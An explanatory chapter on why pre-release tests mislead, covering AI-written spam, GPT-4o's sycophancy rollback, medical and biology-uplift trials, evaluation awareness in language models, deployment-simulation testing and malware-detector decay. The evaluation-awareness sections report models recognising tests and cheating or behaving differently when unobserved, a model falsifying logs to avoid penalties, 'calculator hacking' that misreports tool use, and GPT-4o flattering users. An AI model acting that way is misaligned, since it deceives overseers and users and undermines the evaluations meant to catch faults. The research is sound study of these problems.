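Language models have made it much easier to rewrite a message. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda Networks, a cybersecurity company, estimate that language models had written at least about 51% of the spam in their dataset by April 2025. The figure for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money, was about 14% (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

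The researchers had no record of who or what had written each message, so they trained detectors to recognise machine-written text. KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI* explains that they treated mail from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as human-written. Any such message that the detector flagged was a false positive. If the detector flags a share g of later mail and its false-positive rate is r, then

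share written by language models ≥ (g − r) / (1 − r).

This gives a minimum because a detector may also miss some machine-written messages. The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate r, which comes from old mail, has stayed the same. But people may have begun to write more like chatbots, or spammers may have changed their style for other reasons. Suppose a detector flags 52% of spam and has a false-positive rate of 2%. The minimum is then 51%. If the false-positive rate had risen to 10%, the minimum would fall only to 47%. The same error would reduce an estimate of 14% to about 6%, so the figure for business email compromise is more sensitive to changes in r.

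Wang's article reports that over 51% of spam emails are now generated with AI, but omits the reference to the dataset behind the estimate. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, omits it too. The estimate describes unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had collected up to April 2025. It does not establish the share of AI-generated messages in spam worldwide or measure whether such messages get past filters more often.

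Language models could help spammers evade filters. The Columbia researchers found evidence that attackers use them to polish emails and to produce several versions of the same email. Polishing removes the bad spelling and grammar that might otherwise give spam away. Varied wording makes it harder to recognise a message by comparing it with known spam, a method that filters have used for more than twenty years. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, a language model would reduce the cost of each change, so the spammer could make more of them. Rewriting also resembles the synonym version of the game, in which the adversary-aware filter missed the most spam.

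However, filters do not rely on wording alone. SpamAssassin also checks lists of known spam sources, but Guerra and colleagues had to turn these checks off because they could not reconstruct the old lists. Their results therefore describe only part of the filter, which may still catch a perfectly written advert if it comes from a blacklisted server. Asaf Cidon, one of the leaders of the Columbia study, told TechRepublic that machine-written spam was not worrying as long as it remained text. Shein also reports that attackers run A/B tests, which compare how different versions of a message perform. These tests are a practical form of the probing that Lowd and Meek studied, and attackers can use a language model to write as many versions as they need.

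## Language models: tests before release and behaviour in use

The developers of a spam filter at least know that it will receive emails, but a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, receives whatever people type. Within a second, it may get a tax question, a broken program and an account of a divorce. Nobody has a complete list of its uses from which to draw a test set.

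### No fixed set of uses

The deployment distribution Q of a language model also changes from one release to the next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), OpenAI's study of its own models, lists several causes, including new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits. The release itself causes some of these changes. If developers connect a model to a new tool, its inputs start to include that tool's output, which no earlier conversation contained. If the model gets better at programming, people may give it harder programming tasks.

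Performative prediction also occurs within a single conversation. Even if the same people asked two models the same opening questions, the models would receive different later inputs, because each user message responds to what the model has just written.

Williams and colleagues tracked how often ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in use may explain only part of the variation. Still, anyone who quotes a single misbehaviour rate for a model should say which weeks it comes from.

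Privacy limits the use of real conversations as test data. The study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details automatically. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects they least want on record, and companies use business accounts for confidential work. As with the missing radar angles, collecting more of the permitted conversations would not show how a model behaves in the excluded ones.

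### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

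The update had gone through the company's usual checks.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's replies seemed right in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem mentioned |
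| Small trial with users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against a few testers' unease. It relied on the quantitative results, which it later called the wrong decision.

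The user trial is the most instructive part because its participants were real users asking their own questions, which made the test inputs much closer to Q than any fixed set of questions could be. The problem was that OpenAI recorded thumbs-up ratings, which show that a person liked a reply but are only a proxy for whether it was good for them. Flattery makes people like a reply more without making it better for them.

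The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The training and the trial therefore shared a fault, as both halves of the photographs did in the tank legend. Both counted users' approval, so a model that learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well in the trial.

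OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was much shorter than its second. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time, and noted that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called this account "relatively thin" and compared the second one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account describes the review process and adds that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Neither account gives the size of the trial or how often the model flattered people before and after the update, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation.

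The mistake was more serious because people were using ChatGPT differently. OpenAI writes that they had begun to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Excessive agreement does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone asking for a recipe.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to publish known limitations with each update. A sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this failure. The promise to take testers' concerns seriously is probably more useful for catching new kinds of failure, although it will sometimes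 hold back a model that has nothing wrong with it.

### Medical advice with a person in the loop

Many tests of language models leave out the people who will use the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission matters. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

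The Oxford-led team gave the full scenarios to three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. The team then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to use either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

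In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms.

The larger loss came afterwards, when people left the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than choosing among the models' suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down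 in a dark room.

The two kinds of test differ in both the input x and the outcome y. One gives the model a doctor's complete description and scores the model's answer, while the other gives it an ordinary person's message and scores the person's decision. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did with the models. The team scored the models on 236 questions, matched to the scenarios, from a medical licensing benchmark. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

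Tests in which a language model played the patient also failed to predict how real people would do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real participants. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

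The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might try harder. But they had a clear written description of their symptoms, which real patients do not have. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions might obtain some of the missing information. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether users would make better decisions with models that score higher on benchmarks.

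### Novices in a biology laboratory

A similar gap affects tests of dangerous capabilities. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, which has raised the fear that they could help untrained people make viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this possibility. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models with their safety filters off. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

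Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). If one more person in the first group had finished, the rates would have been nearly equal. The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

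The trial showed signs of a modest benefit. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, the team combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with a slightly lower chance of success or with one more than twice as high. They give some reason to doubt a much larger effect in these conditions.

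Written tests may have overstated the models' usefulness because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration.

The trial's result may not carry over to later use either. The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants had four hours of training in using them. The laboratory was already equipped, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing.

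### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model can often recognise that its input comes from a test, much as an X-ray network can recognise which hospital took a picture. Researchers call this ability in language models evaluation awareness. It matters most in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to cheat.

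A simple calculation shows when awareness makes a test misleading. Let a be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, and b the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Let t be its rate of misbehaviour when it treats a case as a test, and m the rate when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike,

misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in the test = (a − b) × (m − t).

With made-up values of a = 80%, b = 10%, t = 1% and m = 5%, the misbehaviour rate is 1.8% in the test and 4.6% in use. If m equals t, the two rates are the same however common awareness is. If t is higher than m, the test makes the model look worse than it is.

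Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in several ways, which give very different results. Williams and colleagues applied three to GPT-5.2. In the first, they showed a separate copy of the model the record of a conversation and asked whether it came from a test. The other two examine the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. One counts explicit statements that the model is in an alignment test, and the other counts "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model.

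| Share of cases | Tests of scheming | Tests of cheating for reward | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 99.99% | 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows how well the model can distinguish tests from real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. As with the X-ray network, the model's ability to tell the two sources apart does not show that it uses that ability.

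A model's awareness of being tested can increase without any training on alignment tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported such an increase during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of the training used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on an OpenAI research blog, examined the increase more closely. Longer reasoning did not explain it, since metagaming, or thinking about how a task is scored, also increased in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is useful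 for earning rewards.

Written reasoning is an uncertain guide, however. In one test in the OpenAI post, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that training stage and the release of o3, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to leave thoughts about scoring out of its written reasoning.

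Later models still show the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In the system card published with Mythos 5, Anthropic added that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and not always put into words. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

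For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was aware of being tested and judged whether they were connected to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they were connected in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because 43% is roughly an estimate of a in the formula above, and correcting the test result also requires m − t.

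### Does awareness change behaviour?

Researchers can estimate the effect of test awareness by suppressing the internal signals associated with it and running the test again, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. The system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and little effect on other tests. The model may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse in practice than its tests suggested. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that reasoning about whether a request is a test is part of how the model detects misuse, and would protect it in real use too. The experiment may also understate the difference between tests and real use, because suppression had little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words.

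A cruder method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task where the model could cheat, and tried it with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without the line and 53% with it. These results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who compared the two models in an obvious test would greatly overestimate the improvement.

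Models can also do worse in tests than in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cited in discussing the problem. The study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

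The models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. When a model's reasoning identified the aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it took the aim to be resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it treated the genuine warnings as a trick. Some of this difference may arise because cases with an obvious aim are also easier, and the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test.

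### Tests built from real conversations

If artificial questions are unrepresentative and easy to recognise, developers can try real ones. OpenAI announced in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that it had started doing this before releases. Williams and colleagues describe the method.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
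2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use a language model as a grader to count each known kind, and treat its rate as a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

The last step is unusual and valuable because it turns a safety test into a prediction that can be proved wrong. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method once after the model's release.

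The simulated replies were hard to tell from real use, with 5.12% classified as tests compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The forecasts were also more accurate than those from OpenAI's older method, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. Of the 13 rates of disallowed content that changed by at least half between releases, the new method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 and the old method for 7.

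A forecast that the rates would not change was harder to beat, just as old official figures had been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate changed by at least half. These cases matter most, but developers do not know before release which rates will change that much.

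The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what people asked. Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

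This suggests that people's requests did not change drastically over the few months between these releases. Williams and colleagues rightly don't assume this would hold for a model with important new abilities, since old conversations contain no attempts to use those abilities.

Tools make realistic conditions especially hard to reproduce. A model working on a program may issue hundreds of commands, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Running an untested model on the real files and services could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and asked a judge model to pick the real record from a pair. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past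 tool responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% means that the two are indistinguishable. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

The method also replaces only one reply, and all earlier replies come from the old model, so a fault that builds up over many exchanges may not appear. Preliminary attempts to simulate several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Even so, a month of flattery could affect a person very differently from a single flattering reply, and counting flattering replies would not measure that effect. Sycophancy like that in the GPT-4o update might have shown up in single replies, but only if the search in step 3 flagged it as a fault.

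Outsiders cannot run the full test because they have no access to the conversations. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes WildChat good enough for a rough independent check, at least of ordinary chat.

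Developers can learn little about rare disasters or deliberate attacks from a random sample of everyday use. Rare disasters need separate forecasting methods, and fixed sets of attacks overstate a model's resistance to people who adapt, as spammers do. Developers can also add tests based on past failures, as OpenAI did in 2026 after incidents led it to pause internal use of a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI argues that tests should match real use in the length of tasks as well as their mix, and reports that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

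## Designing tests that resemble later use

OpenAI had to simulate conversations and tools to bring its tests closer to real use. Researchers who study malware (harmful software) can achieve much of that realism just by changing which examples they use for training and which for testing. They have public collections of millions of Android apps with dates attached, so they can train a detector on one year's apps and measure how well it would have detected malware among the next year's.

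### One detector, two splits

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined Android malware detectors with published scores of up to 0.99. These are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall (this field's name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. If 90% of a detector's alarms are correct but it finds only 10% of the malware, its F1 score is 0.18.

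The team gathered 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and set the share of malware at about 10%, because estimates for Android apps in general range from 6% to 19%. They tested two well-known detectors. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the way an app's functions call one another. For the usual test, the team shuffled all the apps, trained on nine-tenths and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time. For the time-ordered test, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. They also ran both tests with 90% malware, because the published result of 0.99 came from a collection that was 86% malware.

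| F1 score | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled apps | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered apps | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Flagging every app | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last row is a calculation added for comparison and is not in the study. If 90% of the apps are malware, a program that flags every app is right 90% of the time and misses no malware, so its F1 is 0.95. The two detectors score about the same in the time-ordered test with 90% malware. Their scores are high only because the test contains so few harmless apps that they could wrongly flag.

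Shuffling inflates the score because malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a shuffled split usually divides each family between the training and test sets. In use, a detector must also handle families that emerged after its training. *AndroTruth* (2025) suggests that new families are only part of the problem. It tested classifiers that identify a piece of malware's family. They did much worse on later years than in a shuffled test, although every family in the later test had also appeared in training. The families had probably changed, but the classifiers trained on the earliest years also had less training data.

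Pendlebury and colleagues found a less obvious fault in tests where the malware and the harmless apps came from different periods. Android gains new functions every year, so if all the malware in the collection is older, a detector can learn that an app which uses a recent function is harmless. In a test with this fault, Drebin scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, well above their time-ordered scores. Martins da Cruz and Cormack had seen a similar effect in spam filters trained on old legitimate mail and new spam.

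The team therefore proposed three rules for a realistic test.

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps date from the same months.
3. The share of malware in the test is close to the share in use.

The third rule does not apply to the training set. Developers who want their detector to miss less malware, and who can accept more false alarms, may train it on extra malware.

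### Measuring decline over time

A single score for two years of apps does not show whether a detector got worse during them. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate the score for each month separately and summarise the months with a measure they call area under time:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2,

where f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.8 and 0.6, and the AUT is 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT. Someone who plans to replace the detector after a month should prefer the first one, so the monthly scores matter as well as the summary.

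Over the two test years, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 for F1, 0.75 for precision and 0.48 for recall. Most of its alarms were still correct, but it failed to detect about half of the malware. As with the missed tanks, users may never learn of the malware it missed.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier study with the same title, used 259,230 apps and a four-year test period. Drebin's score fell from an F1 of 0.85 on shuffled apps to an AUT of 0.50, and the score of a deep-learning detector that used the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.49. The earlier study had found deep learning the most durable of three methods over two years. In the longer test, deep learning led Drebin in the second year, fell behind in the third and had no advantage overall, so the earlier ranking depended partly on the choice of test period.

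A test should also imitate how the owners will maintain the system. The scores above are for detectors that nobody updates. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps with correct labels, its AUT rose to 0.79. That would require labelling more than 200,000 apps. Labelling only the 1% that Drebin was least sure about, or about 42 apps a month, raised the AUT to 0.63.

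Even a time-ordered test can contain some knowledge of the future. Both studies took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work that found these verdicts take about a year to settle. The researchers had settled verdicts on the apps of late 2014, but a company training a detector at the start of 2015 would not have had them yet. The same problem affected comparisons of Google Flu Trends with the CDC's final figures. Both malware studies also left out apps flagged by one to three programs, which removed many of the hardest cases.

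### How quickly malware detectors age

Larger collections of apps confirm that Android malware detectors can perform much worse on later apps. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four kinds of detector on those from the first two years. The best detector's results on apps from the training period were as follows.

| Apps in the test | F1 | Share of malware missed | Share of harmless apps flagged |
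|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, held out | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The collection breaks the third rule, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malware and harmless apps but could not find enough malware for some recent years. F1 depends on that mix, so the change in mix may explain part of its fall. However, the share of malware missed, which does not depend on the mix, rose just as sharply. The results also varied widely from year to year. The F1 scores for 2016–17 have a standard deviation of 28 points, so the average describes a typical year poorly.

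Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, repeated the exercise with 858,859 apps and found an even steeper fall for the same kind of detector, from 91.6% in the training period to 40.3% and then 35.7%. They also combined three kinds of evidence (an app's contents, its behaviour when run, and the structure of its code), hoping that detectors would stay effective for longer. The best combination reached 47.9% in the years furthest from the training period. That figure is probably optimistic, because they reported the best combination for each test after seeing the results. They also had to drop apps that their tools could not fully analyse, which could include malware designed to resist analysis.

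Other kinds of file change more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of Windows programs and obtained an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. For PDF files the figure was 0.97, but only over ten weeks. The Windows malware may also have been easier to recognise, since at least 40 antivirus programs had flagged each example. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of a detector built on the same Windows features fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. A developer therefore cannot assume that their system will decline at the same rate as someone else's, and needs dated data to measure the decline. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that data collected at a single moment contains no drift, however it is split.

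### One link detector, three sources of data

Data from the same months can still differ by source. Sanders and Saxe (2017), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, tested this at Sophos, a security company, with a neural network that detects malicious web links. They trained three copies of the network, each on 10 million links from a different source, all from January 2017. The sources were VirusTotal, Sophos's own data, and a combination of harmless links from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and malicious links from PhishTank, a list of phishing sites. They tested each copy on February and March links from all three sources.

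The copy trained on Sophos's links did best on later Sophos links but poorly on links from other sources. The copy trained on VirusTotal's links did best on links from unfamiliar sources, perhaps because even the harmless links that people send to VirusTotal tend to look suspicious, which forces a detector to make finer distinctions. The third copy did badly elsewhere, as expected, because its training set contained only 17,893 malicious links, compared with 400,000 in each of the others. That training set also had the same fault as the tank photographs, since all its harmless links came from one place and all its malicious links from another.

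A fourth copy, trained on a third of each set, matched or nearly matched the best single-source copy on every test, and sometimes beat it. This is a good argument for mixing sources, but it doesn't show how the mixed detector would do on a new source, because it had trained on all three test sources. To find out, the team could have trained it on two sources and tested it on the third.

The copy trained on VirusTotal's links also did unexpectedly badly on later links from VirusTotal. Although the data contained millions of links, Sanders and Saxe traced this almost entirely to one popular website that accounted for many of them. Antivirus companies had changed their verdict on the site, so links that looked the same as before now had a different label.

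### Holding out whole groups

Developers can also split data by hospital, camera, region or period, keeping every example from a group on the same side of the split. They choose the groups according to what they want to claim. A hospital that will use a model on its own future patients needs to test it on later records from patients who are not in the training data. A company that sells the model to other hospitals needs to test it on hospitals that supplied no training data. If the company promises that the model will work at new hospitals next year, the test records should also be later than the training data.

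The number of groups limits how much such a test can establish. Suppose a company holds out each of five hospitals in turn and finds an average accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a 95% range for a sixth hospital is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/g),

where s is the standard deviation, g is the number of hospitals and t is 2.78 when g is 5. The range is 80% ± 15 points, or 65% to 95%. Collecting a million more images from the same five hospitals would hardly narrow it. The sixth hospital could also fall outside the range if it is unlike the other five, which may all be research hospitals that keep unusually good records.

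Developers must also keep the held-out groups out of every other step of the work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that researchers let test data influence training when they use the whole dataset, before splitting it, to calculate how to rescale their measurements. Choosing features using the whole dataset can cause the same problem. Kamol and colleagues chose theirs using only training apps from 2013, whereas Haque and colleagues appear to have used apps from every year.

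*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned such splits into a public benchmark. Its datasets include tissue images from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different automatic cameras, and satellite images from different years and regions. Miller and colleagues found that on the tissue images, known as Camelyon17, accuracy at hospitals seen in training poorly predicted accuracy at a new one.

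Researchers have proposed many training methods to close these gaps, often by discouraging a model from using features that behave differently from one group to another, but the results have been disappointing, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found. Shiori Sagawa and others later added unlabelled examples to WILDS, and methods designed to learn from them had limited success. Methods aimed at a known fault can work much better, as Peng and colleagues showed when they trained radar networks to ignore the clutter around a vehicle. So it helps to identify a model's fault before choosing a method.

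### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and others, mostly at Google, described one reason why models with the same test score can perform very differently in use. They called it underspecification, which means that the training data and method do not determine which of many equally accurate models the developers will get. They trained the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the network's starting values. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data but differed much more on harder tests, including one that used photographs of the eye from a type of camera absent from the training data.

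For example, suppose 85% of the tank photographs are cloudy and 85% of the others are sunny. A rule based on brightness then scores 85% on the held-out pictures, the same as a rule based on the tank's outline. Because the scores are equal, chance may decide which rule the network learns, although only the outline rule would still work in the field.

A test designed to separate such models is called a stress test. Developers can score a model separately on kinds of case that an average score hides, such as tanks photographed in sunshine. They can test it on data from a new place, period or device. They can also change one thing in an input, such as its brightness, and check whether the answer changes when it should not. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes this last method as metamorphic testing. It needs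 no labels, because it compares the model's answers with each other. It cannot establish accuracy, because a detector that answers "no tank" to every picture would pass.

Because of underspecification, retraining a model that passed its stress tests may produce one that would fail them, even with the same method and data. A team should therefore repeat the tests after each retraining. If it uses stress-test scores to choose among many models, it also needs fresh data to estimate the chosen model's performance fairly.

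### Foreseeing the gaps before deployment

Stress tests help only if they resemble something the system will encounter in use. Developers can use the following procedure to decide which tests to run.

1. Name the population of the claim. This means stating which people or objects the system will judge, where, and over what period. Lin and colleagues add that a count of failures needs a denominator, since a car that drives more miles has more chances to crash.
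2. List what could not be collected. The list might include seasons, places, new equipment, and outcomes that nobody recorded.
3. Ask what differed between the classes during collection. Differences in date, device, location or staff could all become shortcuts. The people who gathered the data often know about differences that the files do not record.
4. Ask who gains from defeating the system. It also helps to ask what they could change, how much effort that would take, and how they would find out whether it had worked.
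5. Rehearse each answer as a test. If winter data will be missing at launch, for example, the developers can leave out another season and see how much accuracy falls.

Suppose a council wants roadside cameras to detect drivers who are holding a phone. In a shuffled test, a company's detector found 98% of phones and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other drivers. The council expects about one driver in 200 to be holding a phone. It wants to use the detector on every vehicle that passes 40 sites, day and night, for a year, so those vehicles are the population the test should represent.

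The company took its pictures of phones on a closed track in June, with volunteers in twelve cars. Its pictures of drivers without phones show real daytime traffic at four sites. It has no pictures taken at night, in winter or at the other 36 sites. The two classes differ in the road, the cars, the drivers and probably the camera position. Drivers who want to avoid a fine can easily defeat the system by holding the phone lower, but they will learn slowly what works because a fine may take weeks to arrive.

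The company rehearses these answers and gets the following invented results.

| Rehearsal | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out one road site at a time | Flags 2% of drivers without phones at the new site |
| Photograph the volunteers on the track without phones | Flags 70% of them |
| Black out the windscreen in the track pictures and retrain | Still separates track pictures from road pictures almost perfectly |
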